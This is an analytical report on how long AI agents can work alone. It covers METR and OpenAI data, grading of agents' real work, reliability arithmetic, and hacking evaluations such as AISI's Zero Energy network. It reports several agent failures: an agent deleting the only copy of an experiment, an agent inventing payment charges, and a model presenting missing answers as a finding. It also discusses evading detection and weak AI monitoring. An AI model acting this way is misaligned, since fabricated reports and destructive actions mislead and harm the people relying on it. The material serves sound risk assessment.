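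Some of these choices probably make the agents look better than they are. The outcome of a clearly defined task is easier to establish, so excluding uncertain cases likely removes more of the messy work, where agents do worse. If a language model estimated the human times, they may also be too long, as such estimates usually were in METR's study of its own staff's sessions.

Counting only the tasks that an agent finished without help can understate what it can do. A researcher may step in after a change of mind, or because answering a question is quicker than letting the agent find the answer. The task then doesn't count, even if the agent would have finished it alone. According to the September report, over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention, so the total number of successes was more than twice the number without help.

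The tasks also changed between March and October. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better choices could explain part of the improvement. For example, suppose 30% of tasks are watching training runs and 70% are writing inference code. At the success rates above, agents would complete 41% of them. With an even split, they would complete 52%, although no agent had improved. This concern is realistic because the September report lists watching runs among the kinds of work that had grown most since January.

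People may also respond to better agents by giving them harder jobs, which can hide progress. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of Codex inside and outside OpenAI. The share of individual users who had given it at least one task estimated to take a human more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Grouping tasks by length corrects for some of this, but two four-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty.

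At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in a main technical support channel. This evidence doesn't depend on classifying outcomes. OpenAI's staff say agents are especially good at finding faults in the company's research systems, which would explain why researchers asked for less help.

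### A rough time horizon for OpenAI's tasks

METR's curve can turn these success rates into a time horizon. The following is rough arithmetic, because two points are the bare minimum for fitting the curve and each point covers a range of task lengths. Taking the middle of each range, 3 hours and 6 hours, the formula is the same as before:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

In March, the odds of success were 0.30 (0.23/0.77) on 3-hour tasks and 0.15 (0.13/0.87) on 6-hour tasks. Doubling the task length halved the odds, so β is 1 and the 50% horizon h is 3 × 0.30, or about 0.9 hours.

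In October, the odds were 0.85 at 3 hours and 0.54 at 6 hours. Doubling the task length now multiplied the odds by 0.63, which gives a β of 0.66 and a horizon of about 2.3 hours. The horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months. That is 1.4 doublings, or one every five months.

METR's figures, from Kinniment and colleagues, give the best public models horizons of up to 27 hours, 11 to 12 times OpenAI's October figure. OpenAI's figure is close to the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR first measured for GPT-5, released 14 months earlier. On this rough comparison, agents' unaided performance on real research tasks is a little over a year behind their performance on METR's tasks.

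Growth also looks slower on real work. A doubling every five months is about fivefold growth in a year, compared with tenfold at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months. But the result depends on the success rate, because the curve became flatter between March and October. The same two curves give these task lengths at other rates:

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
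|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 6 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months |

Someone who accepts a success rate of one in three would see progress almost as fast as METR reports, but someone who needs four successes in five would see very little.

The last row is the least reliable because it depends on extending the curve to tasks of about 15 minutes from data on tasks of two hours or more. A slightly worse result on long tasks would make the agents look much better on short ones. If success on the 4–8 hour tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would barely change, at about 2.5 hours, but the 80% horizon would rise from 17 minutes to 30.

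OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the lower success rates because an intern can ask for help. The October curve, extended to 24 hours of work (three working days), predicts that an agent working alone would succeed about 18% of the time.

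### Naam's case against the benchmark forecasts

Naam argues that companies' internal data refute the popular forecasts built on METR's graph. METR does not measure every new model, and sometimes takes a while to measure the others. Forecasters estimate the missing results with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate how METR's horizons have risen with the index, then use a new model's score to estimate the horizon METR would measure.

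Naam finds that for the models the companies were using, this method gives 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The Google figure is based on the company's model card (the document describing a model's abilities and risks) for Gemini 4 Argon. For the best model available on 1 September, the method gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The horizon projected in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

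Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives Naam's horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The 12 minutes is reasonably close to the 17 minutes from the rough curve above, given how sensitive that figure is, so Naam's account of how agents perform at OpenAI seems fair. The two companies' figures also roughly agree, although that means less if the companies counted success differently.

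The long horizons on the other side of the comparison are weaker evidence, because they come from extending a trend and METR did not measure them. Measured horizons give a smaller gap. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In METR's March note, the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was just over an hour, about 11 times shorter than its 50% horizon. If a 50% horizon of 27 hours is also 4 to 11 times longer than the matching 80% horizon, the 80% horizon is about 2.5 to 7 hours. That is 12 to 34 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, which puts a factor of 33 near the top of the range and a factor of 133 far above it.

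Another reason to be wary of the index is that two models with nearly equal ECI scores performed very differently on Epoch AI's own work, described below. Naam responds in an addendum to the objections that ECI might not be the ideal measure, that some delegated tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic may simply be far ahead.

Naam also claims that the gap is growing every month. At 80% success, the rough curves support this, since OpenAI's horizon barely moved. The evidence at 50% is mixed. OpenAI's doubling time is longer than METR's, which would widen the gap. But in early 2026 METR's leading horizon of 12 hours was about 13 times OpenAI's March figure, and by the autumn the gap was slightly smaller. Both comparisons are fairly weak, because METR changed its tasks in between and the leading model in early 2026 was Anthropic's, not the one OpenAI's researchers were using.

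### Whose hours, and which tasks?

Much of the gap may come from measuring human time differently. METR times newcomers, so if OpenAI's estimates are closer to what its own researchers would need, OpenAI would list a much shorter time for the same job. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Multiplying OpenAI's October horizon by 5 to 18 gives 12 to 42 hours, a range that includes METR's 27 hours.

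This could explain the entire gap at 50%, but the 5-to-18 range comes from only four small jobs, and OpenAI's reports refer to the time "a human" would take without saying how well that person knows the project. And if an agent can do only what an experienced researcher finishes in a couple of hours, it doesn't help an employer that a newcomer would have needed three days.

Tasks that no agent could finish alone are a bigger problem for the 80% figures. METR designs its tasks so that an agent has everything it needs, but a task that a researcher delegates might turn out to require a password, access to another team's data, or a decision only the researcher can make. If one in five tasks were like this, even a perfect agent could succeed on no more than 80% of them overall and would have no useful 80% horizon.

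If a fifth of the October tasks in each group were impossible without help, a share made up for illustration, agents would have succeeded on 57.5% of the possible 2–4 hour tasks and 44% of the possible 4–8 hour ones. Refitting the curve to those rates gives a 50% horizon of 4.4 hours instead of 2.3, and an 80% horizon of 46 minutes instead of 17. Even a smaller share of impossible tasks would lower the 80% horizon by a larger proportion than the 50% one.

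Whether to exclude such tasks depends on the purpose. A researcher deciding whether to leave an agent alone overnight needs to know how often it will get stuck for any reason, while someone estimating the agent's skill should leave out failures that a password would have prevented. Naam's figures suit the first purpose better, and they are a poor guide to what the same agent could do with full access and complete instructions.

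The objection that Anthropic may be far ahead is hard to test because Anthropic has not published figures like OpenAI's. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. OpenAI counts tasks that agents complete without help, so the two companies' numbers aren't directly comparable.

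OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful despite the failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. For more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once, so any one failure matters less. The median researcher's usage in October would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices. In interviews, though, researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgement.

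### Epoch AI grades agents as employees

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own work and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The tasks include designing graphics and planning research projects, and agents have to gather the context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would hand a task over to an agent only if it scored 100%. It would have rejected or returned every result if an employee had submitted it.

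Some of the failures were basic errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but it put so much information into one chart that readers would have struggled to find the point. The models generally did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks where they had to infer a pattern from examples or make a judgement.

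*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two that lead the ECI. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although their ECI scores are nearly the same. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to check its own results.

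An agent that meets 82% of the criteria can still leave most jobs incomplete. If a task had ten criteria and the agent had an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten about one time in seven. It would need about a 93% chance on each to meet all ten half the time. Real errors are not independent, and the criteria that agents miss may be the hardest ones. Hong and colleagues give the example of research planning, where models can suggest promising directions but struggle to turn them into experiments that somebody could run.

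Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that agents have mastered makes the test harder and keeps the average score down, so the average alone would understate progress. The tasks and standards come from one small organisation, but the results are a useful check on OpenAI's data because people graded them by hand.

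### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update included tasks of this kind, such as designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reported poor results on both, but its account is third-hand. Kinniment and colleagues themselves put more emphasis on improvement, finding that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks, and that they are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too. Both accounts can be right, because if designs are rated only as useful or not useful, progress won't show until a design is good enough to use.

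Anthropic's researchers found a similar weakness when they tested whether models can tell a good research proposal from a bad one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had confident preferences. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

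Random guessing would score 50%, so the model was a little over a third of the way from guessing to human performance. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the model may have been only slightly better than guessing. The pairs were also comparatively easy, because Baig and colleagues had removed those the researchers were unsure about. Although the task is small, choosing well between proposals is important because a team that starts with a poor one can lose months.

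Although models are worse at judgement, they are still improving at it, as Todd (2026) points out in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*. Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. One of Todd's examples is a Redwood Research benchmark that measures how closely models' scores for over a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety match experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028. GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in a benchmark of realistic legal work in March 2026, but GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

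These results are good evidence that AI progress is not confined to mathematics and coding. They are weaker evidence about judgement in real work, because a benchmark needs a way to score answers. Once experts have scored a thousand arguments, anyone can automatically check a model's answers against those scores. A researcher who has to come up with a new argument, or decide which of ten projects to spend the next year on, has no expert scores to check against.

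### Why training favours work that can be checked

Reinforcement learning works best when attempts can be scored quickly, cheaply and accurately. A coding task with a test suite meets these conditions. The model can try a repair hundreds of times, the computer can score each attempt within minutes, and a passing result is at least some evidence that the repair works. Training can then favour the approaches that passed.

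Choosing a research direction meets none of these conditions. It may take six months of work to find out whether an idea was good, and even then the answer is often unclear, because a good idea can fail through bad luck or poor execution. The team usually can't go back and try the other nine ideas to see whether one would have done better. Baig and colleagues give an example from safety research, forecasting the risks of future AI systems. Nobody can score such a forecast until those systems exist.

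Developers can use human graders instead, but people are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Even after discussion and filtering, the researchers in the proposal study would agree with a typical choice only about three quarters of the time. A model trained on human scores may also learn to impress the graders, because that is easier than being right.

Todd replies that some work is easier to check than other work, but that the usual training methods still work on tasks that take longer to check, only more slowly. Todd adds that some of what models learn from coding and mathematics carries over to other work. OpenAI's figures are consistent with some carry-over, because agents improved a great deal between March and October on tasks that researchers chose for their own purposes, not because they were easy to score. But the delegated tasks also changed, so it is impossible to say how much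 of the improvement came from training.

Ease of checking also doesn't explain all of the differences in OpenAI's data. Agents succeeded on only 25% of the tasks involving inference code, even though engineers can run this code, time it and compare its output with the old version's, which should make it well suited to reinforcement learning. The tasks may have been longer than average, or they may have required knowledge of OpenAI's own systems that the agents lacked.

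## Why would longer unsupervised work make an AI more dangerous?

A long task isn't harmful in itself. An agent that does weeks of human work to rebuild a biology toolkit threatens nobody. The worry about autonomy comes from an argument with four premises:

- Very large harms usually take a long chain of skilled work.
- Few people have the skills, which is one of the things that keeps such harms rare.
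- Agents that can carry longer chains alone make up for missing skills.
- The more an agent does on one instruction, the more of its actions nobody checks.

### Long projects and scarce skills

A group that wanted to cut off a region's electricity for weeks would have to learn how the grid works, get into the control network, stay unnoticed and anticipate how engineers would restore the power. Each stage depends on what the group learned in the one before, so it couldn't hire a hundred strangers to do the work in an hour each.

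Some serious harms need only short tasks, though. One careless command can erase a hospital's records. A fraudster can have an agent write a million letters, which METR would count as a task of a few minutes repeated a million times. An agent may also supply the single fact someone needs to finish a dangerous project. A short time horizon is no evidence that an agent can't cause harms like these. Longer horizons add danger mainly where the work is hard to divide into short tasks.

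Skills matter because few people have both the desire to do harm and the expertise to do it. In an imaginary country of 100 million, one person in 100,000 wants to kill a great many others, and one in 1,000 has the training to do it. If the desire and the training are unrelated, about 1,000 people have the desire, but only about one of them has the training. An agent that fully replaced the training would raise the number of people both willing and able to kill from one to 1,000. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why replacing experts could be more dangerous than making existing experts a little faster.

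An agent could not replace everything a dangerous project needs. A person with perfect instructions for a weapon still needs materials, equipment, somewhere to work unnoticed, and hands-on practice with the procedure. An agent that works through a computer can give advice about these things but can't do the physical work. As in Kwa's model of research output, more of one input helps little when another is scarce and irreplaceable. This objection is strong when the harm is physical but weak when the whole project takes place on computers.

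Defenders can use the same agents. A software company can have them search its code for faults and fix them before an attacker finds them. If both sides improve equally, attackers may not come out ahead. Much depends on what else each side has to do. An agent might write a fix in an hour, but thousands of organisations then have to install it, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't. A new vaccine needs trials and factories, however quickly an agent designs it. Better defence could cancel out much of the danger, but often only after a delay that gives attackers time to act.

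### More actions for each instruction

A working month is about 167 hours. If an agent can handle only 15-minute tasks, someone has to assign 668 of them and look at each result. With 27-hour tasks, that number falls to about six. Every hand-over is a chance to notice that something has gone wrong. In a criminal project with human helpers, it is also a chance for a helper to refuse or call the police.

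How long agents can work alone is a separate question from whether they would ever act against their operators' wishes. A night nurse, for example, may work alone for hours, and the patients are safe partly because the nurse means them well.

An agent can do a lot of damage without bad intent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a piece of software. It deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and destroyed weeks of computation. The benchmark still counted the task as solved, and a person who checked only the result would not have known about the deletion. Someone approving each command could have stopped it.

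Other AI models could do the checking, but those in the study did it poorly. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in each run, then asked six leading models to find it. The best model found it in 27% of software engineering runs and 32% of command-line runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. A much smaller model that the team trained on marked runs did better, so the larger models may have done poorly partly because they hadn't been trained for this task.

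### Why METR chose one month

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to one month of work to forecast when AI might produce large economic value and be capable of catastrophic actions. They chose that length based on the time new employees take to settle in and on Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023).

Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed grading artificial general intelligence (AGI) by how much time human experts get to do the same tasks. A "t-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks like answering questions about a short text, and a one-day AGI at tasks like negotiating a business deal. A one-month AGI would have to be better than most experts at founding a startup, writing a new operating system or making scientific discoveries. Ngo makes no claim about catastrophe in the post.

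METR's marker is a much lower bar. It covers only software and research tasks, and an agent reaches it by succeeding on half of its attempts, without having to beat most experts. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the narrower range in a footnote, but add that such a system may still be quite capable in general, because AI abilities in different areas have tended to go together.

The paper's only claim about danger is that it "cannot rule out" that a system able to do one-month tasks, even at 50% reliability, could transform society and perhaps cause catastrophic harm. It gives no probability and doesn't explain how a month of software work could lead to a catastrophe, and none of its experiments tests whether it could.

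There is also no reason to expect a sudden change at 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of gotree may already have been a month's work for a person. The kind of work matters as well as its length. A commenter on Ngo's post contrasted summarising a 10,000-page book with inventing a new kind of laser sensor, where each idea builds on others the researcher has only just had. Ngo agreed that one-month tasks would not all become possible at once, but expected them to become possible closer together than people might otherwise think.

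### Ten steps at 90%

The danger of a long project also depends on how likely the agent is to finish it. Suppose a project has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the project. The chance of success is then 0.9^10, or about 35%.

With n steps and a success rate of p on each, the chance is pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to one half:

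n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If steps fail independently and any failure ruins the task, an agent has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps at 90% reliability per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes projects ten times as long possible, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If the chance of failing is the same in every minute, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. The 99% horizon is then about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or about 23 minutes for an agent whose 50% horizon is 27 hours.

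In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton found a better fit to the data. Hamilton's curve can be written as

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how the failure rate changes. A k of 1 gives the constant rate. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were around 0.6, which means that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. For the agent with a 27-hour horizon, this cuts the 99% horizon from 23 minutes to about 84 seconds. But its chance of completing a task ten times as long as its horizon rises from one in 1,000 to about 6%. That would be a big difference to somebody who can keep trying. Ord warns that METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives very different 99% horizons, so nobody knows how long those really are.

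Such a curve also can't show what happens within a single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. The successes on very long tasks then come mostly from the easy ones, so the average failure rate appears to fall even though each task's own rate stays the same. In that case, the 6% would mean that the agent can do a few of these very long tasks fairly reliably and the rest hardly ever.

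Making a task longer can also make its early steps harder. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of simple calculations. The model got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same 24 were the first half of a chain of 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second small model showed the same pattern. Larger agents may be less affected, but a month-long project could still be harder for them than its steps would be separately.

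### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In the ten-step example, the project succeeds 35% of the time if every mistake is fatal. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, each step effectively succeeds 95% of the time, and the project succeeds 60% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the project succeeds 90% of the time, the same as if the error rate on each step were cut from 10% to 1%.

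Agents have become better at changing course when an action fails. Kwa and colleagues reviewed failed runs and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it properly.

Sinha and colleagues also found that models did better when they reasoned before answering. The task was to look up numbers and keep a running total. Models that answered immediately, even large ones, made more mistakes when their input included their earlier mistakes. Models that reasoned first did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps.

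Mistakes are harder to recover from in realistic tasks. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, command-line work and science. After their first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. Recovery depended heavily on feedback. Software engineering agents often overlooked their own mistakes but recovered because the environment exposed them, whereas agents doing command-line work were more likely to notice an error and stay stuck. Similarly, in *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though one first repeated 468 rejected placements. Agents struggled when they received no sign that anything was wrong.

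*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents' silent mistakes in ordinary desktop programs. One agent, asked to audit subscriptions, skipped seven real payment profiles and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the invented figures were in a saved memo and a draft post. When the researchers put six agents back into the middle of their own failed runs, the agents noticed a problem in only 20 to 38% of cases. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in less than a quarter of cases. None of the six recovered when the mistake was 25 steps back, by which time the screenshot of it had dropped out of the agent's memory. The study leaves out runs in which agents corrected themselves in time, so it understates how well they recover.

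An agent is more likely to complete a harmful project if each step gives a clear sign of whether it worked, as trying a password does. Making a chemical is harder to check because a faulty batch may look just like a good one.

### Trying again

Somebody who can start over doesn't need a reliable agent. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

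1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

An AI agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. In Kwa and colleagues' study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged, so ten attempts would often cost less than hiring the expert.

But attempts at the same task are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Suppose an agent always fails on a third of tasks and always succeeds on another third, as GPT-5 does on two-hour tasks, and succeeds half the time on the rest. With one attempt at each task, it would succeed on 50% of them. With ten attempts at each, it would succeed at least once on just under two thirds, and further attempts could not raise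 that share above two thirds.

This limit doesn't rule out success for somebody who can try many times or choose among many targets. An agent with a true success rate of 5% on a task would fail all six of METR's runs about 74% of the time, but somebody who could make 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. Many criminals also don't mind which target they hit. If a third of companies are impossible for an agent to break into, a thief can move on to the others. The limit offers more protection against somebody who needs one particular thing to work.

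A successful attempt is also of little use if nobody can recognise it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, argue that recognising the right answer is the bottleneck in repeated sampling. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Ten attempts will include the right answer 97% of the time. But a user who can't check the answers and picks the most common one will usually be wrong, and more attempts make this more likely.

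A model that judges the attempts can help, though how much depends on the kind of task. When Rahman and colleagues used their small trained model to choose among several runs, the success rate rose from 82% to 90% on command-line tasks, but only from 50% to 53% on biological data analysis.

### When failure has a price

Some failures make another attempt impossible. An alarm goes off, the police arrive, or the only sample is gone. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt ends the whole project. The project succeeds if the current attempt works, or if it fails without ending the project and a later one works. With independent attempts and no limit on their number, the chance of eventual success is

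P = s / (s + d(1 − s))

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Failure never ends the project | One failure in five ends it | Every failure ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 36% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 1% |

An agent with a given time horizon can therefore pose very different risks, depending on whether its failures are harmless to the user, visible or final. An agent with a 1% chance of success is a serious threat if its user can keep trying indefinitely without consequences and can recognise success. If one failure in five leads to an arrest, the same agent is nearly useless. Security measures that make failed attempts riskier for the user can reduce the danger even if they leave the agent just as capable.

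In May 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, objected to the alarm over METR's graph. He argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph requiring only 50% success is no evidence of reliable performance. This is a good objection to letting an agent handle a bank's payments unsupervised, but it is much weaker for misuse. As a commenter on the article pointed out, people who check an agent's work can keep the successes and discard the rest, and an attacker can do the same.

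In an accident, the agent's failure itself causes the harm. If an agent has a 1% chance of destroying something valuable on each job, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 jobs is 63%. Each further attempt adds to the risk, and having a backup may matter more than the agent's horizon. A more reliable agent would cause fewer of these accidents, but it would also be more useful to someone who wants to cause damage on purpose.

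## What does autonomy add to hacking and biological misuse?

An agent can do nearly all the work of breaking into a computer network, because that work takes place on computers. Making a biological weapon also takes physical work in a laboratory, where an agent can only give advice. Longer time horizons therefore affect these two kinds of misuse differently, and the evidence on hacking is much better.

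### Why hacking suits agents

An attacker who tries to exploit a flaw in a program usually knows at once whether it worked, because, for example, a protected file either opens or doesn't. Capture-the-flag challenges use the same principle to test AI models. Testers hide secret text (the flag) in a vulnerable system, and an agent that produces the text must have broken in. Code can check the answer, so developers can train models on these challenges much as they do on programming tasks.

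Failure also has few consequences at this stage. An attacker can download a copy of a widely used program and have an agent try to break it thousands of times in private, so the chance that a failure ends the whole project (d in the earlier retry formula) is close to zero. That chance can be much higher on somebody else's live network, where one clumsy step can set off an alarm and end the attack.

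An agent can also replace scarce skills. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of engineers with no security training who asked Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. METR warns that such stories can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem and checking the result. Even so, the engineers got an exploit they could not have written themselves.

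### Time horizons for hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons for hacking much as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning the model would be expected to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert that long.

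In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which means the horizons would grow nearly sixfold a year instead of just under threefold. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results.

Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Without that limit, both models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

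There are only six tasks, and AISI has timed few people on them. Still, the contrast with ordinary work is striking. A rough estimate put the 80% horizon for OpenAI's internal research tasks at only 17 minutes in October. The two measures use different tasks and completion times from different people, so the ratio between them means little. Much of the gap probably exists because the hacking tasks are self-contained and have an exact test of success.

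### Attacks on whole networks

A real attack combines many such tasks. To test this, AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent must work through alone. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company, from looking around the network to taking it over. AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the agent starts with access to the network.

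| Simulated network | Defences | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | None | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | None | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
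| Zero Energy | Automatic only | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Automatic only | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Automatic only | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

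The newer version finished twice as often as the first, which may have taken only a small improvement at each step. If steps were independent and any failure ended the attack, finishing 3 times in 10 would require a 96.3% success rate at each step, and 6 times in 10 would require 98.4%. Agents can retry a failed step in these tests, so their success rates on each try at a step were probably lower.

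More computing power also helps agents carry out cyber attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same two networks. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, the agents progressed further by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money can therefore get further with the same model.

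Neither network had staff or software to stop an intruder, and AISI did not penalise actions that would set off security alerts, so d in the retry formula was zero. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and that the tests could not establish more.

### A harder network

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that the simulation has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time, but both Astra models solved it in every completed run.

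In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run. The agents formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, a way of working that AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

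Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the agent always succeeds, since an agent with a true success rate of 80% would have such a streak about 7% of the time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also describes a set-up mistake that gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they began like an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to break in from outside.

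The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. It had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them. The typical attack takes 15 hours, so a security team that noticed something odd in the third hour could disconnect the machine and change the passwords before the attack finished. None of the agent's 12 runs faced that kind of response.

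### Staying unnoticed

Another test suggests that avoiding detection is still a weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports separate scores for the different skills an attacker needs:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The newer model scored perfectly on the first two skills but had hardly improved on the third. If an attack had to evade detection three times, with an independent 52% chance each time, it would stay hidden only about one time in seven. Those odds would be poor for a thief targeting one particular bank, but may be good enough for a thief who can move on to other targets.

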